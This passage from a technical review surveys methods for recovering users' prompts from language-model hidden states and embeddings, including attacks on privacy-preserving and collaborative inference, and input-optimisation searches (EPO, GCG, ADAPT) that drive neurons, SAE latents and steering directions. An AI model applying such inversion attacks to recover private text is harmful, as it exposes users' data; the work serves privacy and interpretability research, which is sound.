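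The most direct approach is to measure the terms in Stevinson and colleagues' formula. An SAE can approximate the string's hidden state as a sum of latents, and each latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by the overlap of its direction with the target. If most of the total comes from one or two latents that also account for the activation in ordinary passages, the string is probably a real example of the feature. If it comes from dozens of latents that ordinary passages rarely activate together, interference is the better explanation. However, SAEs learn from ordinary text and leave part of each hidden state unexplained, so they may be least accurate on the strings we most need to explain.

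## Experiments that recover a known text from its hidden states

Even if only one text could have produced a hidden state, a search may fail to find it. To test this, researchers run a model on a text, give the hidden states to a search algorithm, and compare its output with the original text. In most of these experiments, the algorithm has access to the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer.

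### One token at a time

Because attention at each position uses only the current and earlier tokens, someone who has every hidden state can recover the text one token at a time, from left to right. For ten GPT-2 tokens, this takes at most about 500,000 trials.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, used this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make the hidden states differ slightly between two runs on the same text. The algorithm therefore accepts any token whose hidden state is within a small threshold of the target, and takes the closest token if none passes. To save time, it tries tokens in order of their next-token probability under the model, most probable first. It tests about 100 tokens per position on average, while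 a random order would require testing half the vocabulary. Recovering a 50-token text usually takes about two minutes.

On 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, the algorithm recovered every text exactly from all six Gemma layers tested, and at least 99.7% of the texts from each Llama layer. The few errors occurred mainly at line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, as in "the price price was high". The model predicts other tokens at these places, so the search tried wrong tokens first and sometimes accepted one that fell within the threshold.

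SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, orders the candidates by gradient. At each position, it puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the distance between the vector's hidden state and the target, and move the vector to reduce that distance.
2. Find the nearest token that the search has not yet tried at this position, and run the model on it.
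3. If the resulting hidden state is within a set tolerance of the target, add the token to the recovered text and go on to the next position. Otherwise, rule the token out.

The search never tries the same token twice at a position, so each position needs at most one trial per token in the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on the smallest GPT-2 with 100 texts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful and 10 random.

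| Method | Tokens recovered | Mean time per text |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| The same search with candidates in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

PEZ updates all positions at once, without confirming one token before guessing the next. Its failure is evidence for working from left to right, but not for using gradients, since trying candidate tokens in random order also recovered the text perfectly.

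The random version's running time, which Nikolaou and colleagues call infeasible, seems to come mostly from testing tokens one by one. Recovering a 20-token text takes about 500,000 random trials on average, at 8 milliseconds each. EPO, which tests candidates in batches, takes 2.6 milliseconds per candidate on a model about a hundred times larger. A batched version of the random search could probably finish in minutes.

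SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token texts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried about 60 tokens per position for Mistral and 270 for Llama, or 0.2% of each vocabulary. It took 55 seconds per token for Llama, while the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues needs two or three. Differences in hardware and in how much computation each program reuses may explain part of this gap. For ordinary prose, a language model's next-word predictions still seem to guide the search better than the gradient does. Those predictions are useless for a random string, where only the gradient shortens the search.

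### One decision per token

Słowikowski and Majewski separate the continuous search from the choice of a token, which lets them observe how the search proceeds and where it fails. Their algorithm also works from left to right. At each position, it runs Adam for up to K steps on an adjustable vector to bring the resulting hidden state close to the target. It then ranks the vocabulary by distance from the vector, runs the model on up to C tokens, starting with the nearest, and accepts the first one that reproduces the target within a tolerance. If none does, it takes the nearest.

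They tested three settings on ten-token web texts with the smallest GPT-2:

| Steps K | Candidates C | Texts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

Exact recovery requires ten correct tokens in a row, so a recovery rate of 66.9% means that the search found the right token about 96% of the time when the earlier tokens were correct.

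Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise to 97.5% to the wider candidate window. When the search chose a wrong token, the right one was usually not far down the list, and further steps did not bring it to the top. But the last setting also doubles the number of steps. In a separate test with C fixed at 2,000, exact recovery reached 84% after 2,000 steps, so the extra steps may account for more than half of the improvement. A window of 10,000 tokens covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so for the hardest tokens the continuous search does little more than rule out the other four fifths.

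In a test on 100 of these texts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token. The most accurate of the other algorithm's three settings recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds. SIPIT tests a real token after every step and stops as soon as one matches, while the other algorithm keeps optimising until the vector converges.

Most of the errors involved very common words. In a batch of 450 texts run with the middle setting, 417 of 542 wrong decisions involved tokens that begin with a space, which is how GPT-2 marks the start of a word. The tokens most often involved were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such words lie close together, so a small error in the vector ranks a nearby token above the correct one, while the embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther apart. They suggest that a random password might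 be easier to recover than a sentence.

The counts alone do not establish this. Most tokens in English prose begin with a space, and function words are the most common, so they would top a list of errors even if every token were equally difficult. The search's error rate for each kind of token would be better evidence. However, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* reports the same difficulty with "of" and punctuation in much larger models, which makes the explanation more plausible.

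### Detecting errors without the original

Słowikowski and Majewski found that an attacker can check whether a recovered text is correct without the original, which would not be available in a real attack. After choosing each token, their algorithm runs the model on it, measures how far its hidden state is from the target, and adds that distance to a running total. If every token is right, the total stays at about 10^-11. At the first wrong token it jumps, and it keeps rising because every later hidden state depends on the mistake. By the tenth token, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

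This is a re-encoding check at every position, so it shows where the first error occurred. A searcher could go back to that position and test the rest of the vocabulary, which should repair most failures of this kind. Słowikowski and Majewski present this signal as an advantage over SIPIT, but SIPIT accepts a token only if it passes a similar test, so a completed run is already evidence of success.

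The gap is so wide because the searcher can reproduce the original computation almost exactly. If the owner adds noise to the hidden states before sharing them, correct tokens will also leave a difference, and the gap will shrink. The experiments cover only one small model and ten-token English texts.

### All positions together in larger models

Dong and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and optimised all positions at once. They began with the softmax mixtures of Song and Raghunathan, which require adjusting about 128,000 scores per position for Llama-3 8B. The loss stopped falling early and changing the learning rate did not help, so they concluded that the search gets caught in local minima.

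*Prompt Inversion Attack* proposes another cause. At a softmax temperature of 1, the derivative with respect to the score of token v at position i is

∂L/∂zᵢᵥ = wᵢᵥ (e(v) − eᵢ) · ∇ᵢ,

where wᵢᵥ is the token's weight in the mixture, e(v) is its embedding, eᵢ is the mixture itself and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to eᵢ. In an even mixture of 32,000 tokens, each weight is 1/32,000, so nearly all the derivatives are close to zero even when ∇ᵢ is large. This can be only part of the explanation. Adam and its variants, which Dong and colleagues used, rescale small gradients unless they are extremely small, and SODA recovered short texts from a small model with softmax mixtures.

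Dong and colleagues replaced the scores with two other methods. Embedding Recovery adjusts the input vectors directly, starting from zero, and then picks the token with the highest cosine similarity to each vector. It worked well for early layers, but at layer 8 of Llama-2 7B the gradients grew to around 10^12, and many vectors ended up near the wrong tokens.

Token Basis Selection is meant for deeper layers. It represents each input vector as a combination of 4,096 fixed, mutually perpendicular vectors computed from the embedding matrix. The search adjusts the coefficients, and an arctangent function limits the size of the resulting vector's entries. Dong and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to searching over 4,096 numbers per position instead of 128,000, but Embedding Recovery also adjusts 4,096 numbers. The perpendicular vectors cannot be what keeps the gradients small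 either, because they only rotate the coordinates, which does not change a gradient's length. The limit on the entries and the different starting point are more likely reasons.

They tested the methods on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens with Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers:

| Method | Layer | Texts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax mixtures | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
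| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

F1 here counts matching tokens, including those in the wrong place.

Token Basis Selection recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens, the longest example, from its hidden states at layer 16 of Llama-3 8B with an F1 of 86.88. F1 alone could overstate the accuracy of the recovery, because any two long English texts share many common tokens. But on long descriptions of mental health problems, the method also scored about 90 out of 100 on BLEU, which rewards matching sequences of words, so most of the text in those descriptions was in the right order.

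Every long text recovered from Llama-3 contained errors. In one, "ex-boyfriend" became "ex-boy boy friend" because the right token, "friend", was only the third most similar to the optimised vector. The algorithm never runs the model on its candidates, so it could not detect that a token slightly farther away would match the target better.

The results also vary between models, for reasons that are not yet known. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a programming model, the same method exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection. Dong and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from constants that Qwen models add in the attention step, but they did not test this.

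### Testing candidates after the optimisation

*Prompt Inversion Attack*, by Qu, Zhou and colleagues, measures how much it helps to run the model on several candidates. In the setup they studied, several people each host some of a model's layers and pass the hidden states on. With four participants and the 80-layer Llama-65B, the last participant receives the hidden states after layer 60 and could try to work out what the user typed.

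The search first optimises the input vectors at all positions, with a penalty on each vector's distance from the nearest real token. It then goes through the text from left to right. At each position, it takes the ten tokens nearest to the vector and the ten that a smaller language model considers most likely to come next, runs the large model on all of them, and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the target. On airline reviews, the share of tokens that it recovered in the right position depended on both parts:

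| Optimisation | Nearest token chosen | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With the penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Testing candidates added 27 points without the penalty and 34 with it. The best earlier method in the comparison, a trained decoder, recovered 22.8%.

Qu and colleagues prove that testing the whole vocabulary at each position would recover every token, but they considered this too slow for a model of this size. Doubling the length of both candidate lists made hardly any difference, so the missed tokens were probably far down both. One review opens with a flight number, "JP650", which came back as "pp250". A language model has almost no context at that point, so it cannot predict the number. After the first word of the second sentence, which is also wrong, the recovered review is identical to the original for more than a hundred words. An early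 mistake does less damage here than in the GPT-2 experiments because the search keeps the best candidate even when it is not an exact match.

Names and technical terms are not always the easiest things to recover, as the flight number also shows. Qu and colleagues recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full, because such terms often consist of several tokens and one wrong token spoils the whole term. If each token has an 88.4% chance of being right, a three-token name will be fully right about 69% of the time.

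Recovery got worse with depth for both groups. With Llama-65B, the share of correct tokens fell from 92% after 20 layers to 88% after 60. Depth mainly affects the optimisation rather than how much of the text the layers retain, since Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every text from layers 1 to 26 of two models by testing tokens one position at a time.

All these methods rely on knowing the model's weights. When Dong and colleagues took hidden states from models derived from Llama-3 and searched with Llama-3 or an approximate copy of the target model, F1 fell to between 15 and 43. Qu and colleagues did better in a similar situation, recovering 85% of the tokens from a fine-tuned Llama-65B by estimating the unknown weight changes together with the text. The two groups also got different results with noise. Dong and colleagues found that Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful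 even at the lowest noise level they tried, while the attack by Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of tokens under noise strong enough to damage the model's own output. The groups used different kinds of noise on different models, so these results do not show which method is more robust.

### When there is only one vector

A search that has only the last hidden state cannot confirm the first token before guessing the second. *Rep2Text* (2025), a study of how much text a single hidden state retains, notes that the methods of Dong and colleagues do not apply to this case because they need the hidden states of all tokens. The closest test of pure search is the SODA experiment, whose target amounted to one final hidden state of a small model. SODA recovered only 14% of ten-token texts, while SIPIT makes no errors at that length when given the hidden states at every position. The texts in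 the SODA experiment were random, and ordinary prose might be easier to recover because a language model could suggest likely words.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, use language-model suggestions to search from sentence embeddings. Their method, ZSinvert, extends partial texts with likely next tokens, as BEAST does, and keeps the 30 whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target. The first round asks the language model to tell a story. Each later round asks for a sentence similar to the result so far. For passages of 32 tokens, the search gave these results with four embedding models:

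| Embedding model | Cosine similarity to target × 100 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GTE | 97 | 38 |
| GTR | 94 | 32 |
| GTE-Qwen | 90 | 23 |
| Contriever | 90 | 59 |

The search matched GTE's embeddings most closely, but it recovered far more of the original wording from Contriever's. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so a paraphrase can come very close to the target.

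Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model to guess the original text from the texts that the search had found, without seeing the target embedding. Its corrections raised F1 to between 50 and 60 but lowered the cosine similarity to the target for every embedding model, so a closer match to these embeddings does not reliably indicate a better recovery. The figures in the table may also partly reflect this training, because each round after the first starts from a corrected text.

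Search recovers mostly the subject of a text from a single embedding. For example, one email, headed "St. Lucie County", is about printing a picture and the hope that it will make money. The search returned "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" The place, the picture and the money are right, but the congratulations are invented. In a test on company emails, GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of such reconstructions leaked something. This was a lenient test, because any information about the original counted as a leak.

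The method can fail under less favourable conditions. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) applied a similar search to embeddings that each summarise four tokens and contain added noise. The search recovered almost none of the wording, either from the sequence of embeddings or from their average. Both tests included the noise, so they do not show how much protection the averaging provides.

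Zero2Text, a newer method by Kim and colleagues, requires less knowledge of the target embedding model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a language model writes candidate sentences, and the searcher queries the target model without access to its weights. The method uses the outputs to fit a linear map between the searcher's own embeddings and those of the target model, updating it during the search.

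### Recovery and use

Recovering a text from its hidden states is enough to show a privacy harm, because the text is exposed whether or not the model uses the information in those states. Exact recovery is only weak evidence about which information the model uses, which is what interpretability researchers want to know. The theorem that guarantees a unique match also covers models with random weights, so left-to-right search should recover a text even from an untrained model's hidden states.

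Thomas and colleagues recovered text from hidden states shuffled as in some privacy schemes, which scramble the entries of each hidden state and the order of the positions before sharing them. Their search sorts the entries of the candidate and target vectors before comparing them, and checks each candidate against every position it has not yet matched. It recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the texts exactly, depending on the model and layer. The model's own later layers could not make sensible use of the shuffled vectors, because those layers depend on the order of the entries.

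Nikolaou and colleagues argue that unique hidden states give interpretability a sound foundation, because when a method fails to find some information in them, the information is still there. But if a hidden state contains every detail of its text, finding a particular detail there doesn't show that the model uses it. To learn which details the model uses, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as Huang and colleagues did with their addition model.

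## Experiments that maximise a neuron, direction or feature

When the target is a neuron, a direction or a latent, there is no original text to compare with the result, so researchers judge a search by the activation it reaches. Neurons and latents differ widely in how active they become, so this activation needs a baseline. The usual baselines are the target's activations on random strings and on the passages in a corpus that activate it most. Some researchers also compare against text that a chatbot wrote when asked to activate the target.

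### Output tokens and neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B with 12-token texts. Their simplest target was a chosen next word. The score was the word's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so it is positive when the word is the model's top prediction. They rejected candidates that contained a variant of the chosen word, because otherwise the search often just repeated the word.

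For "dog", one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a score of 0.97 and a perplexity of 91. That perplexity is fairly ordinary for the Pile, where 121 is one standard deviation above the mean for passages this short. The highest score for "dog" was 4.62, but that string had a perplexity of 18,840. Fluent texts came closer to the highest scores for the other two words tested. For "AI", a text with a perplexity of 128 scored 2.85, compared with 4.54 for the best string of any kind. For "grand", a text with a perplexity of 115 scored 3.48, compared with 4.87.

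They then ran EPO once on each of six neurons, chosen only by their position in the model. The results show how much activation the search had to give up to keep the text fluent:

| Layer | Highest activation, perplexity below 100 | Highest activation, any text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 |

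The neuron in layer 17 kept 84% of its activation under the limit, and the one in layer 7 kept 6%. A single run is too little evidence to conclude that the first responds to something people write about and the second does not. The 60 runs on the "for example" neuron ended at very different activations, so a second run on the layer 7 neuron might have found a fluent text that the first run missed.

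The 60 runs together are a better test of search against a corpus. Thompson and colleagues compared the resulting texts with the 64 highest-activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for ordinary text, the optimised texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages. The 60 searches processed about a ninth as many tokens as the scan of the corpus. For a neuron in layer 3, the search again exceeded the highest activation from a passage, which was 4.6.

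### Random directions

In the same study, Thompson and colleagues also targeted random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful. They drew 50 at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, and searched for texts whose normalised hidden state had the largest dot product with each direction. They compared EPO with the best of 1,024 random strings and with the best passage in 100 million tokens of the Pile. They measured results in standard deviations because some directions are easier to match than others.

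EPO reached the highest activations when any text was allowed. When only EPO's texts with a cross-entropy below 6 counted, the corpus passages did slightly better, though the two sets of results overlapped widely. The limit didn't apply to the corpus passages because people had written them. But the passage that activates a direction most may well be unusual, so applying the same limit to both sets could have removed the small difference.

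If each direction took one run, the 350 searches processed about 320 million tokens, three times as many as the scan, and found nothing better within the limit. EPO could trade activation for fluency, though, and texts whose activation was three standard deviations below the best result for their direction could be about as fluent as the Pile. The search was least successful in the middle layers, and Thompson and colleagues do not explain why.

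A random direction probably doesn't correspond to any one feature, yet in this experiment the search always found text that aligned with it far better than random strings did. A very high activation in any of these experiments therefore doesn't show that a direction encodes something. That would require finding that the texts for a real feature differ from those for random directions, either in what the texts in each group share or in how they affect the model.

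### SAE latents with a limit on fluency

Graham and colleagues moved from neurons to SAE latents. Their benchmark, ContextBench, has 205 latents from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%. They chose the 205 by hand to vary how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether its activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage.

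The score is the highest activation at any token of the text. The activation ratio is this score divided by the highest activation among the latent's corpus examples on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Using the ratio makes latents comparable. One baseline was GPT-4o, which received the corpus examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent and had to write a text that would strongly activate the latent. EPO and its variants received neither the examples nor the description. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted.

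| Method | Beats the best dataset examples | Beats GPT-4o | Average activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 97% | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 99% | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 99% | 3.8 |
| GCG | 69% | 82% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | | 0.45 |

These percentages are probably based on fewer latents than the full benchmark contains, because they are almost identical to those in an appendix table that covers only the 102 latents from Gemma. For 27 of those, GPT-4o wrote no text with a cross-entropy in the accepted range, so EPO's 97% corresponds to 73 wins out of 75.

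The win rates are still more reliable than the average ratios. A corpus example's activation divided by the corpus maximum can't be more than 1, but one example in the data has a ratio of 35. Either the reference value for that latent is wrong, or the two activations were measured differently. Such an error distorts an average, but it doesn't affect a win rate because both methods' activations are divided by the same number.

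GPT-4o's result is surprising because it was given the corpus examples and could have copied one. Instead, it used the examples and the description to write new texts, which usually activated the latent less than the examples did. A model given only examples of ordinary text that activate a latent has to guess which parts matter, while EPO can measure the effect of each token.

The number of different words that activate a latent had the largest effect on the results. For latents with a wide vocabulary, the best method's average ratio was between 2.3 and 14.0 in all nine subgroups that Graham and colleagues compared. For latents that respond to a single word or very few, it was between 1.6 and 2.1 in seven of nine. The subgroups are small, some with only two latents. The difference may arise because a corpus already contains many passages with any one common word, so a search can improve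 little on them when a latent responds only to that word. If a latent responds to fifty related words, a search can pack several of them into one text, which people rarely do. Ratios for EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting rose most with a wide vocabulary and those for GCG rose less, while those for GPT-4o and the corpus examples stayed low.

GPT-4o did much better when the target was a word. In the story task, the aim is to rewrite one sentence so that the model predicts a specified word at the end of the story instead of another. GPT-4o, which was given the desired word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. A writer can easily think of a sentence that makes "injured" a likely ending for a story about a hike, even without access to the model, but there is no such obvious solution when the target is a latent.

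The fluency limit also explains part of the difference on stories. Averaged over all texts, EPO and GPT-4o both improved the score by 2.4, but only 374 of EPO's 940 texts were within the accepted range, and those improved it by 1.8. Some of EPO's success was also trivial. In eight of 20 sampled stories, it had put the desired word itself into the sentence, a shortcut that Thompson and colleagues had ruled out in their own experiment.

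### Raw activation on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues also worked with Gemma 2 2B, but used more latents and no fluency limit. They took 81 latents from each of six layers, between layer 3 and layer 25 of the model's 26, and selected them for variety in the same three properties, which they calculated automatically. Most methods were set to produce texts of 10 tokens, and EPO's could vary from 8 to 15. The comparison used the highest activation that each method reached. Each figure below is the share of latents on which the method in the row beat the one in the column:

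| | GCG | Beam search | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | | 50.2% |

A method can win in this table by a very small margin. Cardoso and colleagues therefore also ranked each optimised text among the 15 most active corpus examples for its latent, and counted a place near the top as a success. ADAPT succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, but the reverse was rare. GCG's wins over ADAPT, on about 30% of the latents, must therefore come mostly from cases where both succeeded or both failed.

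GCG did better than beam search until the last layers, where beam search overtook it. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which is the best argument for combining them, as ADAPT does. ADAPT did about as well as or better than every other method at every layer.

Some of ADAPT's lead may be specific to this test. Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT after seeing how GCG failed on latents, and they ran the other methods with default settings. EPO ran for 50 rounds, whereas Thompson and colleagues ran it for 300. It also used the same penalty strengths at every layer, although latents in the later layers of Gemma 2 typically reach much higher activations than those in the early layers.

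### Why the benchmarks disagree about EPO

EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues. Both comparisons used latents from the same small model, and the two algorithms choose swaps in nearly the same way.

Most of the disagreement comes from which texts the benchmarks count. ContextBench discards gibberish, which is mainly what GCG produces. On the Gemma latents, 754 of EPO's 838 texts were fluent enough to count, but only 124 of GCG's 306 were. ContextBench therefore chose the best valid text for each latent from about seven EPO texts but only one or two GCG texts, and for 22 latents GCG had no valid text. Cardoso and colleagues counted every text, however unreadable, so fluency didn't improve EPO's score, even though much of EPO's search had gone into it.

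They also ran GCG on six texts separately and kept the best result. EPO's six texts shared one pool and soon became versions of each other, so EPO had roughly one independent attempt at each latent, compared with six for GCG.

But fluency can't be the whole explanation. When Graham and colleagues averaged over all texts, valid or not, EPO still had an activation ratio of 3.3, compared with 2.2 for GCG. They also repeated the experiment with the same fluency limit but targeted the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest. GCG then beat EPO on 68% of the latents. EPO beat the corpus examples on 67% of latents, down from 95%, and EPO-Inpainting only tied with the examples.

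Because the ranking reverses, neither order can be treated as a general fact about the algorithms. A text can reach a high peak with one well-chosen token and its context, whereas a high average requires activation at most positions. Graham and colleagues prefer the peak, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by peak activation. For a latent that responds to a whole passage, such as one for French text, the average may better measure what a researcher wants to know.

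For readable text with a high peak activation, the evidence favours EPO with one of its two extensions, EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting. For the highest activation regardless of readability, it favours ADAPT, or several independent runs of GCG if ADAPT is not available. Neither benchmark compares ADAPT with either EPO extension, so it is unclear which would perform better if both had to produce fluent text.

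### Two latents at once

A search can combine targets in a way that a corpus often can't, because passages that strongly activate two unrelated latents may not exist. The obvious score is the sum of the two activations, but the search can then maximise the easier latent and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues instead used a score that rewards balance. For activations a and b it is

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

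Here is how it treats three texts with the same sum:

| Activations | Sum | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 and 1 | 20 | about 5,000 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 10,240 |

The score rises about 250-fold when the second latent becomes slightly active, but only doubles when the two become equally active. It therefore rewards activating both latents much more than balancing them.

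Cardoso and colleagues tried this with ADAPT on latents in layer 25. One responds to text about the Marvel superhero films and another to text about magnets. For this pair, the search found "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", in which "Stark" is the surname of the Marvel hero Iron Man. For the Marvel latent and one that responds to words like "bit" and "little", it found a string that mentions the Avengers and ends in "bits". A third pair combined a latent for magnets with one for the token "syn".

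The search did not work for every pair. It reads both activations at the same position, so no token can activate both latents if each responds only to its own word. In the successful pairs, either one latent responded to a single word and the other stayed active throughout a passage on its topic, or both responded to topics. The passage can then activate one latent through its topic, and the last word can activate the other. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as a brief experiment and give the texts without their activations, so the examples show that the search can combine two features but not how strongly the texts activate them.

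### Latents that stay off

Some searches end with almost no activation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tried the easier task of switching a latent on or off by changing or adding one token. Using a version of GCG, they succeeded for more than 60% of the latents they selected in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but they could not switch on the latents that were least active to begin with. They suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. A search can therefore fail either because the algorithm is weak or because nothing can activate the target. ContextBench avoids some of this ambiguity by leaving out the rarest latents.

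### Directions for a behaviour

Two studies from 2026 judged the search by how the text it found changed the model's answers. This tests whether text that matches a direction also has the effect researchers associate with that direction, which activation alone can't show.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. One of their targets was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They computed a direction for it by subtracting the average hidden state for examples without the behaviour from the average for examples with it. They then used EPO to search for eight tokens that, when added to a question, moved the hidden state as far as possible away from this direction. EPO kept 100 texts at a time and ran for 1,000 rounds.

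They measured how often each model preferred the sycophantic one of two answers. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they also ran it with a random direction and with random swaps in place of gradient-guided ones:

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Sycophancy direction, random swaps | 68.0% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
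| Sycophancy direction, gradient | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |

The results on Pythia-12B show why a control like the random direction is needed. Text optimised for the random direction left the sycophancy rate almost unchanged, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on adding a strange string. The table also supports choosing swaps by gradient, which clearly did better than random swaps on all three models.

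It is less clear that the models became less sycophantic. Saini and colleagues count 50% as complete success, because the model then neither agrees nor disagrees systematically, but a model that picked answers at random would also score 50%. They also found that some of the texts exploited the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and the search produced texts containing "b", which made the model more likely to answer "(B)". Such a text matches the target and changes the measured behaviour without changing how the model responds to the user's opinion. The added texts hardly affected how well Llama and Gemma predicted ordinary prose, though, so the texts had not simply disabled those models.

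Saini and colleagues also built a direction from the 20 SAE latents that differed most between the two sets of examples. The direction is a weighted sum, so it doesn't require all 20 latents to change, unlike the balanced score for two latents. On sycophancy, the results nearly matched those from the ordinary direction for Llama and Qwen, but were worse for Gemma, at 70.7%.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) returns to matching vectors. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's hidden states while it generates text, in order to change its behaviour. Adding it requires access to the model's internals on every run. Akar used a version of GCG to search for a suffix, a string placed after the user's request, that would produce the same hidden states as the steering vector at several positions and in four layers. The search minimised the squared distance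 between the two sets of hidden states.

One steering vector, computed from German texts and their English counterparts, makes a model answer in German. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the suffixes reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly, and Akar reports that they also worked well on new requests and on other models. German is a favourable case because an ordinary instruction to answer in German has the same effect. A search can find an input equivalent to this vector, but it may not find one for a direction that nobody could write an instruction for.

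### Size of the models

The largest model in these experiments is Pythia-12B, which Thompson and colleagues used in the earliest of them, with EPO. Later experiments used models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the detailed comparisons of algorithms come almost entirely from Gemma 2 2B. Searches for a known text have run on models with 65 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent this kind of optimisation, but those searches could usually use the hidden state at every position. Larger models also have more layers, and these experiments don't show whether GCG does worse at deeper layers in general or only near the end of a model.

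## Whether people can read a feature's meaning from the text found

A text that strongly activates a latent is useful for interpretability only if people can tell from it what the latent responds to. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by having three people, one of them an author of the study, rate texts for 60 latents in Gemma 2 2B. Fifty were the latents from their tests of GCG, most of which were difficult. They added ten with an activation ratio above 1 to see whether texts with very high activations are readable.

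For each latent, the raters saw three texts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a constant fluency penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. They scored each text from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | The right general area of meaning, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense in context, but not from the text alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
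| 5 | An obvious pattern that closely matches the dataset examples |

The raters agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.65.

### Unreadable text and failed searches

For texts from GCG, interpretability ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). The great majority of texts that activated their latent more strongly than any dataset example were interpretable. The relationship was weaker at lower activations. Texts from ADAPT, which usually reach higher activations, also received clearly higher ratings.

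Many unreadable texts seem to come from failed searches. Suppose a search on a latent for magnets returns a string of word fragments that activates it a third as strongly as the best dataset example. This result wouldn't show that the latent lacks a clear feature, because a better search might have found "magnet". But the searcher needs the dataset example to recognise the failure, so a corpus is useful even to someone who prefers to search.

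The correlation alone doesn't prove that a text is clearer when it activates a latent more strongly. Latents with simple features may be both easy to activate and easy to recognise, in which case ratings and activations would rise together across latents even if stronger texts for the same latent were no clearer. The ten latents added for their high activations also widen the range of activations, which tends to raise a correlation.

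Comparing ADAPT with GCG avoids the first problem because both methods worked on the same latents. However, ADAPT also proposes tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which could make its texts clearer regardless of the activation they reach. Cardoso and colleagues report a p-value below 10^-8 for ADAPT's advantage, but their test statistic is 4,459.5, and 60 pairs of ratings can produce at most 1,830. The test must therefore have counted each latent more than once, which overstates the certainty.

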